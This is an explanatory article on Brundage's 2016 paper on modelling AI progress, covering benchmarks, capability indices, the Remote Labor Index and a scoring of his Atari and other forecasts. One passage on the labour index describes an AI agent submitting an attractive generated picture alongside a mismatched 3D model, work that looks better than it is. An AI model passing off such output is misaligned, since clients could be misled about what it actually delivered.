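# Miles Brundage's "Modeling Progress in AI" (2016)

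## The paper and the gap it set out to fill

*Modeling Progress in AI* (2016) is a short workshop paper by Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, about how to study the pace of progress in artificial intelligence. Brundage proposes that researchers write down explicit models of how the performance of AI systems changes over time and what drives the change, detailed enough to test against the record or extrapolate from. Many people were making confident claims about the pace of AI in 2015, and Brundage objected that they rarely spelled out their assumptions.

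"Modeling Progress in AI" offers a research programme, without equations, a dataset or dated forecasts. Brundage reviews earlier work, suggests how a modeller might handle hardware, algorithms, human labour and the sub-fields of AI, discusses technological unemployment, and ends with a list of open problems. He calls the results "preliminary contributions". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a later research agenda, says fairly accurately that Brundage "discussed the possibility" of modelling AI progress.

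Brundage posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in December 2015. He presented it on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona, at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It was one of seven contributed talks, according to *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016). On the tentative schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), his slot falls between two talks that illustrate the disagreement he was writing about, Toby Walsh's "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen" and Roman Yampolskiy's "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence".

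Brundage was then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, the only affiliation listed on the paper. Later sources place him at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but he joined after posting the paper. Conn (2015) relayed the institute's advertisement for an AI policy fellow in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* on 8 December 2015, with applications due on 6 January. The institute announced his appointment in its summer 2016 update, and Brundage dates his time there to 2016–2018. According to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, he then spent six years at OpenAI and now directs an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies.

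Brundage came to AI from energy policy. At Arizona State he studied solar power and biofuels and took AI classes on the side, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence* (2017). This may explain some of the paper's outlook, since energy researchers routinely fit curves to falling prices and ask what makes them fall. The paper's references include such work.

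### Arguments on unstated models

Brundage had made the paper's complaint a year earlier, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (2015). He argued that two seemingly unrelated debates, over which jobs are safe from automation and whether AI could threaten human existence, both depend on the "nature, pace, and drivers" of AI progress. He takes an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. If AI spread in the 2010s mainly because people had digitised and simplified the settings in which it works, with no breakthrough in the programs themselves and none coming, then researchers should study how people restructure tasks, and existential risk looks like a distraction. Someone who thinks the programs are improving fast will interpret the same news differently. The two can argue for a long time without either saying how fast AI is progressing or what is driving it.

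A purer case is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design better ones still, in a runaway process. Whether it runs away depends on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls recalcitrance, roughly how strongly a research problem resists further effort. In an invented example, each improvement makes the system 1.5 times as productive at research, but the next improvement takes twice the work. Each step then lasts a third longer than the one before, and the process slows down. If the two numbers are swapped, each step lasts three quarters as long as the one before and, in theory, endlessly many steps fit into four times the length of the first. Brundage lists recalcitrance among the open questions.

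For jobs, the problem was that there were too many theories about which tasks machines would take over. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane held that machines take over routine tasks. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne named social intelligence, creative intelligence, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks to automation over the next two decades. David Autor thought long-established tasks were more exposed than novel ones. Picking goods off warehouse shelves, for example, is routine and therefore exposed on Levy and Murnane's view, but it also requires deft handling of odd objects, which gives it some protection on Frey and Osborne's.

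Brundage's main criticism is that all these theories are static, because each assumes a particular state of the art and doesn't allow for it to change. To put this in symbols, which Brundage does not do, suppose machines can do every task up to some difficulty *a*. A static model fixes *a* and sorts jobs by whether they fall above or below it. In a dynamic model, *a* becomes *a*(*t*), and the modeller also has to explain what changes it. Frey and Osborne do look two decades ahead, but they do it by naming obstacles they expect to last.

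The complaint still applies today. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the automation of AI research from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, covers experts who still start from different assumptions. Most of the evidence that might resolve their disagreements comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### What there is to model

To plot *a*(*t*), a modeller needs something to measure. In AI this is usually performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score that researchers use to compare systems. Brundage cites the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari video games in which a program's result is the points it earns. The best result so far on a task is called the state of the art.

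Scores can rise because of more compute or because of algorithmic progress, and both come up throughout this subject. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, and it now costs a great deal. Epoch AI's *Publications* include a November 2026 estimate that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give better results from the same compute or the same results from less.

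The main questions Brundage wants to answer with a model of AI progress include how hardware and algorithms combine and how much human work goes into each result. Benchmark scores alone don't show whether hardware or algorithms produced a gain. Suppose a score climbs from 60 to 80 in two years. If the laboratory used the same method with ten times the compute, progress over the next two years depends on whether anyone can afford another tenfold increase. But if the gain came from a better method on the same machine, it depends on whether researchers have more ideas.

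### Five literatures, none of them sufficient

Brundage looked for such a model in five bodies of research. The most obvious was AI evaluation, the design of tests for AI systems. Evaluators had produced plenty of scores, but they mostly took one benchmark at a time and recorded how a system did at a given moment, so their results were static in the same sense as the job theories. Readers can't tell from a table of high scores why the scores went up, or whether a gain in one sub-field should lead them to expect a gain in another.

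Technology forecasters have several methods for studying change over time, which a textbook Brundage cites (available in part as O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*) groups into monitoring, expert opinion, trend extrapolation, modelling and scenarios. But when forecasters turned to AI, they focused on the single question of when "human-level AI" would arrive, and often surveyed experts about it. A predicted date says little about the progress leading up to it. Nobody can check the prediction for decades, and it combines abilities, such as speech and dexterity, that may arrive many years apart.

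Writers on AI risk had thought harder than most about where progress might lead, but they often began with systems that already match humans and asked what happens next. This is a reasonable way to study how to control such systems, though it leaves out the years before they exist, which a model of progress has to cover.

Brundage also turned to a less expected source, the study of natural intelligence in people and animals. Psychologists have spent a century working out which mental abilities exist and how to test for them, and his references include a large survey of human cognitive abilities and a textbook on animal cognition. A modeller can borrow metrics from this work, but it doesn't show how quickly machines will improve by those metrics, and there is no strong reason to expect machines to acquire abilities in the order that children do.

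That leaves roadmaps, the planning documents in which an industry or government department sets out what it expects a technology to do and by when. Brundage cites one for American robotics and one for the US military's unmanned vehicles. Roadmaps look closest to what he wanted, since they track several capabilities over time and give some attention to the cost of robot hardware. But their writers set the milestone dates largely by intuition, so a reader who doubts a date has no calculation to check.

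### Four findings from forecasting research

Even if forecasters had mostly asked the wrong question about AI, they had still learned things about forecasting in general. Brundage uses four of their findings as the empirical basis for his proposal: short-term forecasts outperform long-term ones, quantitative forecasts outperform qualitative ones, models outperform intuition, and many technologies improve at a roughly exponential rate. Some of these findings are better supported than others.

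The findings on time horizon and quantitative methods go back to a 2012 review of past technology forecasts by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most other attributes, and that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, concluded that quantitative methods are best at predicting when an event will occur, while experts are best at predicting whether it will. This distinction matters for AI because much of the argument is about whether certain events will occur at all. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about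 computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, which is encouraging, though they could not explain the difference from their data.

The advantage of short horizons is little help in the debates that prompted the paper, because people who worry about mass unemployment or an intelligence explosion are usually thinking in decades. Brundage still took the finding seriously, and *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) adds that short-term forecasts also quickly show the forecaster how reliable they were.

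The evidence that models beat intuition looks thinner. It comes from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), in which Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examine five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on it. Five cases chosen for their fame can't support much of a general ranking, and one of the paper's own comparisons shows how hard ranking is. They write that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than those of Dreyfus, an outsider, but the reverse happened. They have stronger evidence about expert judgement of dates. Predictions of when AI would arrive were scattered, showed no convergence, and did not visibly differ between experts and laypeople. That is a good reason to distrust intuition about timelines, but it doesn't show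 that a model would have done better.

For exponential improvement Brundage could draw on a much larger body of data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies and tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means pretending to stand at some past date, forecasting from the data up to then, and comparing the forecast with what followed. One candidate was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost *C* falls exponentially with time:

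*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · e^(−*mt*)

Another was Wright's law, from 1936, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production *x*:

*C*(*x*) = *k* · *x*^(−*b*)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but it is closely related to Moore's law. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, substituting it into Wright's formula gives a cost proportional to e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. As long as production keeps growing steadily, nobody can tell the laws apart from the cost curve. They differ when production stalls, because only Moore's law predicts that the cost will keep falling.

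This is perhaps the best argument for Brundage's interest in drivers, since a smooth trend can hide the cause that would end it. The result is also harder to apply to AI. Nagy and colleagues worked with costs, and a unit of solar capacity stays much the same from one decade to the next, whereas intelligence has no such unit.

### A model without dates

Brundage does want models to extrapolate, but in the 2015 paper he wrote that the goal of a theory of AI progress is to identify options for influencing the future, "not to predict future progress per se". He welcomed some uncertainty, because people would have no say in a future that was already certain. When Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, asked whether he was trying to predict what would happen and when, he gave a similar answer, saying he wanted at least to understand what was plausible.

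In the 2015 paper, Brundage describes what a model of AI progress should do. It should give people a basis for building scenarios and help them anticipate the effects of policy choices, such as how a government divides its funding among research goals. It should also reflect the variety of research traditions in AI, since different traditions may lead to different societies. A model can do all this without predicting dates. If it showed that progress on some medical task depended mostly on the supply of training data, a health ministry would know how to speed up that progress, even if nobody could name the year in which machines would be able to do the task.

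An explicit model also makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues observe that competing experts too often make broad arguments that don't address each other, and that bringing out the hidden assumptions shows where they actually disagree. If two people use the same model with different values for recalcitrance, they at least know which number to measure.

A model without dates risks becoming too vague to be proved wrong, and Mullins's review includes a warning against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events. Conditional predictions can avoid this problem. Armstrong and colleagues count conditional statements as predictions, and a claim such as "ten times the compute will halve the error rate on this benchmark" can be tested once someone supplies the compute. Brundage's framework allows such claims, but he did not put numbers to any of them.

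## Deciding what to measure

Anyone who wants to test a claim about AI progress first has to decide what to measure. Brundage lists several levels of analysis. A modeller could test a single agent on a wide range of tasks, or a collection of specialised agents, each only on its own speciality. A modeller could also study teams of people and machines, or track conceptual progress in published research instead of scores.

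The right level depends on the question. Brundage's example is a customer service worker whose job involves both perception and language. If one system understands language well and another recognises objects well, counting what specialised agents can do will make it look as if machines can do the whole job. But an employer still can't buy a single system to replace the worker, and combining the two abilities may be hard. Someone forecasting what will happen to this job needs to look at single agents, or to model how hard the abilities are to combine.

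The modeller also has to choose a unit of analysis, meaning what gets scored. In machine vision, it might be an algorithm running on an ordinary home computer, or the same algorithm running on the world's largest cluster. The cluster will probably do better, but the home computer's result is more useful to a company that wants to put vision into a cheap phone app. Results also depend on how much training data exists and how much fine-tuning people have done. Brundage therefore prefers to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, and wants modellers to specify the conditions behind each one, with numbers if possible.

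Let *S*(*c*, *d*, *h*, *t*) be the best score anyone can reach at time *t* with compute *c*, data *d* and human input *h* (the notation is not Brundage's). Each choice of *c*, *d* and *h* gives a different state of the art, and a record of only the highest score mixes them. Brundage co-wrote a fuller accounting of such resources in 2018. Developers now disclose some of these conditions. In the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, some scores have a note on the model's effort setting (which affects how much computation it spends on a problem) or on whether its safeguards were off.

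### Speed and human help

Brundage borrows a distinction between level and speed from the psychologist John Carroll. Level is how well a system performs, and speed is how quickly it does so. Suppose a translation program is as accurate as last year's but takes a tenth of the time. A benchmark that records only accuracy will show no progress, although the program may now be fast enough to interpret a live conversation.

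Brundage also wants to count human input, the work and expertise that people must add for a system to reach a given performance. His example is DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play a wide range of Atari games. It used the same settings for every game, and its developers didn't specify which features of the screen mattered. Separate programs tuned by hand for each game might have scored as many points, but they would have shown much less progress.

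Brundage writes that progress is inversely proportional to human input. This works better as a loose statement than as a formula, because the formula would give infinite progress for a system that needed no input. He adds that the quality of the input matters as well as the amount. If an amateur can now get a result that used to require a graduate student, that is progress even if the score hasn't changed.

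All this holds only when other things are equal. People may put more work into a human-machine team because that improves its performance, and Brundage doesn't want to count the extra work as a step backwards. He also doesn't think human involvement is bad in itself. Making a system easier to understand and work with can benefit society, and it also requires new algorithms.

It can be hard to decide what counts as human input. DeepMind's researchers chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five of the games, so people did adjust the program, though not separately for each game. Whether to include that work depends on whether the modeller wants to measure the effort of inventing a system or of applying it to something new.

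The human work needed to apply a system is easier to measure, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to do so directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The group with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is almost exactly Brundage's comparison, since it holds performance fixed and lets human work vary, but the study was a pilot on a single task.

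### From tasks to general intelligence

A modeller with scores on many tasks also needs a way to relate them. Brundage suggests a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, abilities such as perception or language in the middle, and individual tasks at the bottom. He took the idea from José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher in AI evaluation, who had noticed that AI's sub-fields resemble the abilities in Carroll's model of human intelligence. For example, computer vision roughly corresponds to visual processing in Carroll's model, and natural language processing to reading and writing ability. Carroll derived the model from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

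Brundage admits that the match is imperfect. The sub-fields partly reflect decades of idiosyncratic choices by researchers, and they overlap. Machine learning, for example, helps with language processing. He proposes that modellers use theory and evidence to draw up their own list of abilities, and find metrics for each.

Even good forecasts for every ability wouldn't show how well one system could combine them. Here Brundage turns to Han van der Maas and colleagues, who had asked why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Their answer was that abilities help each other to grow. Brundage would allow negative effects as well, for cases in which a system loses some capability when its designers combine several. He gives no formula, but in van der Maas's model each ability *x*ᵢ settles at

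*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ

where *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach alone and *M*ᵢⱼ is the effect of ability *j* on ability *i*. Take two abilities that would each reach 100 alone. If *M* is 0.2 in both directions, both settle at 125. If *M* is −0.2, both settle at about 83, and a forecaster who looked at the abilities separately would expect too much of the combined system.

### Two attempts to score general ability

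*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds something close to the hierarchy Brundage had in mind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which incorporates Carroll's work and has shaped almost all major IQ tests. It then divides these into narrower abilities, with tasks to test them.

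OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got 7 for solving unfamiliar problems, where GPT-4 had 0, but neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. Both models scored 3 for speed, another of the ten abilities, so it contributed nothing to the 30-point gain.

The scores support Brundage's case for keeping the middle layer visible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread an enormous amount of text each time, which works for short tasks but not for ones that take days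 or weeks.

The definition doesn't estimate how abilities interact. GPT-5 can handle language, mathematics, images and sound, which is some evidence that combining them in one system is feasible. But the total adds up ten scores, which assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces this sum with a family of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would bring its total to zero. That seems too harsh for a model with so many uses, but it shows how much the total depends on the choice of average.

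A human test also may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that the tests' long record with people can't answer. Psychologists can use a digit-recall test to learn about a person's memory partly because people's memories work in broadly similar ways, but a language model has the digits in its input and may also have software tools.

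The research organisation Epoch AI takes almost the opposite approach. Its Capabilities Index reduces 41 benchmarks to one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, is item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

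1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. When capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same gain in capability produces both increases, so comparing the raw scores might wrongly suggest that progress had been much faster in abstract reasoning.

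The index is useful for fitting long trends because it puts old and new models on one scale, even after the older benchmarks become too easy. Its units are arbitrary, though, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that such an index is harder to interpret than a scale tied to something outside AI.

A single score also doesn't show how ability varies across domains. Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The problem is worse when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the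 reverse. No single ranking can fit both patterns, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill axes.

The index can't show whether abilities reinforce each other, as in van der Maas's model. If they do, scores on different benchmarks should rise together. But scores would also rise together if developers trained each new model with more compute and this improved every ability at once, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that finds a strong correlation between many capabilities and training compute.

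A high index score also doesn't guarantee usable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities partly because designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train their models for the test. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

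### Measures suited to jobs

Brundage expected such a gap and thought that forecasts about work needed their own measures. The theories of automation that he criticised as static also differ on what to measure. Levy and Murnane focus on routine tasks, and Frey and Osborne on bottlenecks. Brundage also cites the economist David Deming, who had found that jobs requiring social intelligence were safer in recent decades. The roboticist Daniela Rus thought that machines suited some kinds of perception and manipulation and people suited others, which would make Frey and Osborne's category of perception and manipulation too broad. Repeated measurements could at least show which of the supposed obstacles machines overcome first.

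A universal test of intelligence wouldn't be much help here. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one that adds up an agent's expected reward *V* over every computable environment *μ*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Brundage admires the definition, but it rewards generality even across environments unrelated to anyone's work, and an agent can be very profitable in only a tiny fraction of all environments.

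He would instead start from demand, using surveys or experiments to learn which kinds of agents customers would accept, at what price and with what reliability. The amount of human input a system needs also matters, because one that takes weeks of expert attention for each new client may never pay for itself.

Average performance can also hide the failures that matter most to a company. In an invented example, a human clerk makes a $500 mistake in one case out of a hundred, while a machine makes a mistake in only one out of a thousand, but each leads to a $1 million lawsuit. The machine is ten times as accurate, but its expected damages are $1,000 per case, compared with $5 for the clerk.

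For forecasting, Brundage prefers measures that show degrees of success, such as the Turing Ratio, which compares a machine's performance with a human's and can keep rising after the machine surpasses people. A pass-or-fail test like the Turing test gives the same result every year until a machine passes, so it shows no trend to extrapolate.

Some of Brundage's other variables have little to do with intelligence. Training data may be plentiful for one job and scarce for another. The cost of robot sensors and moving parts matters for physical work, and a robot at a given price will replace workers sooner where wages are high. Jobs also combine several tasks, as Autor had stressed. A waiter brings the food and chats with the customers, so a machine that only carries plates does only part of the waiter's job.

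### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) meets several of these demands. Its 240 finished projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork and include product animations, floor plans and interactive charts. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it.

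When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Mazeika and colleagues also wanted to detect progress on projects that agents failed, so they had judges compare pairs of agents and converted the results into ratings like those used in chess. These ratings measure the degrees of success Brundage wanted. The human professionals were rated 1,000, Manus 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 411.

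Price comes in through a measure they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest acceptable AI cost) / Σ human cost

Suppose there are only two projects. A freelancer charges $200 for the first and $600 for the second, and an agent can do the first acceptably for $2. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls from $800 to $602, so autoflation is about 25%.

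Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months after the launch. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

The unit of analysis changed between rounds, however. In the first round, some agents worked in sessions with a default limit of one hour. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must be due to the better set-up, but probably not most of it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value”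 benchmarks tell us?*, note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after an earlier round of improvements that included a much longer time limit.

The few early successes were mostly creative work, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements, which fits poorly with theories of automation that treat creativity as the main obstacle. Many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own visual work, in architecture or game design for example, which fits better with theories that emphasize perception. The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates did not fall as human completion time rose, so the length of a job was a poor guide to its difficulty for agents.

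The index doesn't test Deming's point about social intelligence, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team, and told the agents not to ask questions. They also excluded open-ended roles and physical labour, so the index doesn't measure the cost of robots, and it captures little about bundling beyond the mix of skills within a single project. Brand and Burnham argue that a high score would mean that people delegate more of their tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, which is some way short of automating whole jobs.

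The measure also doesn't separate the worst failures from harmless ones. An empty file and a plausible but dangerous floor plan each count as one rejected project, though only the floor plan might lead to a lawsuit. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. The judges could open the model and see the problem, but a busy client might not have.

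The index also uses judges instead of paying customers, and it keeps the set of projects fixed while demand changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were already changing what they hire freelancers for and combining tasks in new ways.

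## Forecasting a benchmark and scoring the forecast

A few months after the workshop, Brundage started making numerical forecasts. He chose the Atari games because he thought general game playing was one of the better, though still partial, measures of how well a program learns across different domains.

Researchers usually test a learning program on 49 or 57 of these games. They train a fresh copy on each game and, in the standard version of the test, use the same settings throughout. Raw points can't be compared between games, so they convert them to a human-normalised score:

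score = 100% × (program − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the number of points earned by random play, and "human" is the number earned by a professional game tester at DeepMind. If random play gets 200 points and the tester gets 1,200, a program with 3,200 points scores 300%.

Researchers combine the scores from all the games by taking the median or the mean. Brundage trusted the median more, because a very high score on a single game can inflate the mean. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reported that one game, Video Pinball, dominated the mean.

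### The 2016 forecast

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores so far and extended each series with both a straight line and an exponential curve. He expected the next results to fall between the two. In May he wrote that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median score would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. He specified the "no-op" condition, in which each game begins with a short, random period of inactivity.

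In January 2017 Brundage judged this forecast "about right", since the results in two new DeepMind papers fell roughly at the bottom and top of his range. A year later he put the best median score of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if developers could tune their program for each game. His forecast was too high by the first figure and just about correct by the second.

The two figures seem to come from two papers published in November 2016. PGQL, the program in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, had a median of 145.6% with the same settings for every game. UNREAL, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, reached 250%, but its developers tried 50 combinations of settings on each game.

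The starting condition also complicates scoring the forecast. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) compares Atari programs and attributes UNREAL's 250% to a harder test, in which the program takes over from positions in human experts' games. From no-op starts, the condition Brundage had named, UNREAL's median was 331%, far above his range. The same comparison lists 172% for Prioritized Dueling, an older program that its developers had not tuned game by game.

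So Brundage's forecast was too high, too low or about right, depending on the rules. He had warned in his 2015 paper that there are several states of the art and that modellers need to fix the unit of analysis. But he fixed only the starting condition and not the tuning, which left him free to choose the tuning afterwards, probably without noticing it.

### The 2017 forecasts

Brundage published most of his forecasts for 2017 in one blog post, with a confidence level for each. In January 2018 he reviewed them with help from Marc Bellemare on Atari and Sebastian Ruder on transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another). The last column below shows the squared difference between his stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the forecast was true and 0 if it was false.

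| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A program matches A3C, a 2016 Atari program, with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Scores above 120% in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes | 60% | True | 0.16 |
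| No human beats AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, over five games | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Score above 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| "Really impressive" transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Better-than-human speech recognition on most benchmarks | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in a top-three program at the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | False | 0.36 |

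Some of these outcomes were hard to settle. The StarCraft forecast failed by one place because a program using deep learning came fourth. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes a lot of exploration, one run of a 2016 system had scored well over 120%, but nobody could get that result reliably, so Brundage marked the forecast false.

The forecast about learning from less data depended on how much data A3C had used, and Bellemare couldn't find that figure in the paper that introduced A3C. He first assumed 320 million frames of play, which meant the best new program had narrowly missed the target. Then he compared A3C's mean score from that paper with a learning curve in the UNREAL paper, estimated that A3C had used about a billion frames, and changed his answer to say the target had been met.

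### Working out the Brier score

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps. For *N* forecasts with probabilities *p*ᵢ and outcomes *o*ᵢ, it is

(1/*N*) · Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Brundage reported a score of 0.22 and commented that he "did better than chance, but barely".

Brundage's calculation has twelve terms, although the table above has only eleven forecasts. The extra term is a sub-forecast, made with 60% confidence, that either of two particular methods would help produce the impressive result in transfer learning. He wrote that he wouldn't count it, since there was no such result, but his sum includes it as a miss. The other eleven squared gaps add up to 2.32, which gives a score of 0.21.

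This result is better than it sounds, because most of Brundage's confidence levels were 60% or 70%, and a forecaster who says 60% and is right 60% of the time still averages a score of 0.24. If all his probabilities had been exactly right, he could have expected about 7.8 correct forecasts and a score of 0.19. He got seven correct and scored 0.21.

That score is hard to judge because it depends on the questions. Brundage pointed out that he could have improved his score by adding forecasts that were almost certain to come true, and that nobody knew how predictable AI progress was. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) gave a score of 0.19 to machine-learning researchers' median answers about 32 narrow tasks. Those researchers answered different questions over a longer period, so the two scores can't show who was the better forecaster.

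### More progress or more compute

The three forecasts of Atari scores average 0.12. The other eight average about 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything, so all of Brundage's advantage over chance came from Atari. That advantage reflects fewer independent successes than the table suggests, because any median between 400% and 500% makes the first two forecasts both true.

One program, Ape-X, settled both of them with a median of 434%. It runs 360 copies of the game-playing program at once, some of which explore more than others. The copies send their experience to a shared memory, and a central learner trains mostly on the parts that seem most useful. According to *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Ape-X used 376 processor cores, a graphics chip and 22.8 billion frames for each game. Rainbow, which combined several recent improvements to the learning method, used one graphics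 chip and 200 million frames. Its median was 223%, the best Brundage knew of with resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers.

Ape-X had 114 times as much play to learn from as Rainbow, and this clearly helped. When its developers raised the number of copies from 8 to 256, performance on six test games kept improving, even though they kept the network, the learning rule and the rate of updates the same.

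Bellemare told Brundage that comparing Ape-X with earlier programs wasn't very informative about the technology, because "it's more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers", though he saw some merit in getting such methods to work on large distributed systems. If only results with equal compute counted, he would say the three Atari forecasts had not come true. Marking them false raises their average score from 0.12 to 0.45 and the average for all eleven forecasts from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than chance. Brundage would then have been right on four of the eleven.

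Brundage's forecasts were correct as worded, since they were for the best score with no limit on compute. But several of the main programs before Ape-X, including the original DQN and Prioritized Dueling, had trained on one graphics chip with 200 million frames. The trend he extended was therefore largely a trend in methods. Under those training limits, the best score at the end of 2017 was 223%, well short of even his 300%. The headline score reached his range because DeepMind used far more compute, which he could not have predicted from his graph.

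Brundage concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those based on a few experts, on gut feeling or on the "hotness" of a research area. Transfer learning, for example, was a hot topic in 2016 but was harder than he had realised. This lesson agrees with the earlier research on technology forecasting that he had cited in 2015, but his own evidence for it is mostly the three Atari forecasts, which become his worst group at equal compute.

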